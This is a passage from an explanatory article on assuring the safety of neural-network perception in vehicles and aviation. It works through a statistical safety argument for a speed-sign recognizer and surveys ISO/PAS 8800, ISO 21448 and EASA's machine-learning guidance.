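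Invariance adds no independent examples of any other hazard. Suppose 30 of 3,000 test photographs of signs were taken at night and the recognizer reads all 30 correctly. With 95% confidence, its error rate at night is below 9.5%. Adding three shifted copies of each night photograph would lower this limit to 2.5% if all 120 photographs were treated as independent. But an exactly invariant network must give the copies the same answers as the originals, so the correct limit is still 9.5%.

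An exact invariance can make some safeguards less effective. Suppose a system reads a sign in three camera frames and takes a majority vote. If each reading is wrong 10% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the frames differ only by a shift and the network is exactly shift invariant, it gives the same reading for all three, so the vote is wrong 10% of the time. Real frames also differ in distance, blur and lighting, which gives the vote some value. But using different frames is not enough to justify assuming independent mistakes in the safety argument.

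### An argument for a sign recognizer

Consider a recognizer that receives cropped photographs of signs. The main claim is that in daylight on German roads, it misreads at most 0.1% of the "30" signs it receives, wherever the sign lies within the crop. A fragment of the argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A shift never changes the meaning of the sign | The road-sign standard, which defines meaning by shape, colour and symbols | A shift that pushes part of the "3" out of the picture |
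| The network gives the same answer for every shifted copy | A proof based on its layers, and a test that the installed software matches the proof | A layer that skips positions, or new pixels at the border |
| The network reads centred signs correctly | No mistakes on 3,000 independent photographs of "30" signs | Wrong labels, or several test photographs of the same sign |
| The test photographs represent German roads in daylight | The sampling plan, with records of place, time and weather | A new sign design, or a region missing from the sample |
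| The system stops relying on the recognizer outside these conditions | Tests of the light and rain sensors | Fog that the sensors don't detect |

Only the first two claims involve invariance. They extend the third claim from centred signs to shifted ones, and this step is deterministic. A shifted copy has the same correct label as the original and gets the same answer, so the answer is right for the copy whenever it is right for the original. The third claim is probabilistic. The fourth, which connects the test to use on the road, rests mainly on qualitative reasoning about how the developers chose the photographs.

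The first claim has to be as reliable as the main claim it supports. If the developers had no sign standard and instead asked people to read 300 shifted pictures, they could only show that the rate of such changes is at most 1%, ten times the error rate in the main claim. With 3,000 pictures, the limit falls to 0.1%, but it adds to the 0.1% from the third claim, so the total could still reach 0.2%.

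The second claim is the most likely to fail on a real road, because a moving camera brings new pixels into the picture. If signs were affected at the 2.7% rate that Shifman and Weiss measured for AFC on ordinary photographs, the developers could only claim that at most 0.1% + 2.7% = 2.8% of the signs are misread after the worst one-pixel shift. They would have to replace the proof with a measured rate, or change the system so that the proof applies to the pictures it receives.

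The argument also needs a separate fragment for every other dangerous mistake. For example, the car could misread an "80" sign as "30" and brake sharply on a fast road. The fragment for that mistake can reuse the first two claims, but it needs the test of 3,000 photographs repeated with "80" signs.

### Standards and guidance

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI in road vehicles. It concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument, its term for a safety argument, for each project. It doesn't set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It covers machine learning in general and, according to ISO, does not focus on the details of particular methods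 such as deep neural networks. A team that relies on a built-in invariance therefore has to justify the invariance in its own assurance argument.

An ISO draft from August 2024 contains an example argument for supervised learning with "assurance claim points", where developers add a further argument for trusting an assumption, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence. Developers of the sign recognizer could explain there why a shift preserves the sign's meaning, why the proof applies to real camera pictures, and why the 3,000 photographs are independent.

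The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on the vehicle perceiving its surroundings correctly through sensors and algorithms. This includes a sign recognizer but not an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both and adds a causal model of how an AI system comes to be inadequate for its task, which developers can use to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce the risk. Condurache's table similarly traces concerns back to poor data, poor design or a poor development environment. This kind of causality concerns the development process and doesn't explain why a network gave a particular answer.

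ISO/PAS 8800 and Condurache also treat safety as continuing work. ISO/PAS 8800 includes collecting data from vehicles in use, regularly re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining and re-approving AI systems.

ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026 and plans to replace it with a series called ISO 8800. ISO has registered a first part on vocabulary and describes a second part with general requirements and a safety lifecycle for AI, which later parts can refine for methods such as machine learning. According to DIN, the German standards body, work began in June 2026 on two technical reports, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

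The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean have studied whether developers can guarantee the performance of a neural network. They published a first report in March 2020. Their second report came out of a follow-up project that ran from July 2020 to May 2021.

EASA later issued a concept paper with guidance for two levels of machine-learning applications. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with people and can make decisions under human oversight. The guidance includes a process called learning assurance. EASA saw a need for more research on efficient and practicable ways to show compliance, so it set up a research project, MLEAP, to recommend methods and tools for meeting its requirements.

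This guidance is now moving towards regulation. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems that learn from data, at both levels. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025).

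Some aviation engineers want a stronger guarantee than a statistical test can give. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, a talk for the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, Clavière says that a bound on generalization error is important for ruling out unintended behaviour. Such bounds usually hold only with a stated level of confidence, so Clavière presents a formal method meant to give a mathematical guarantee instead.
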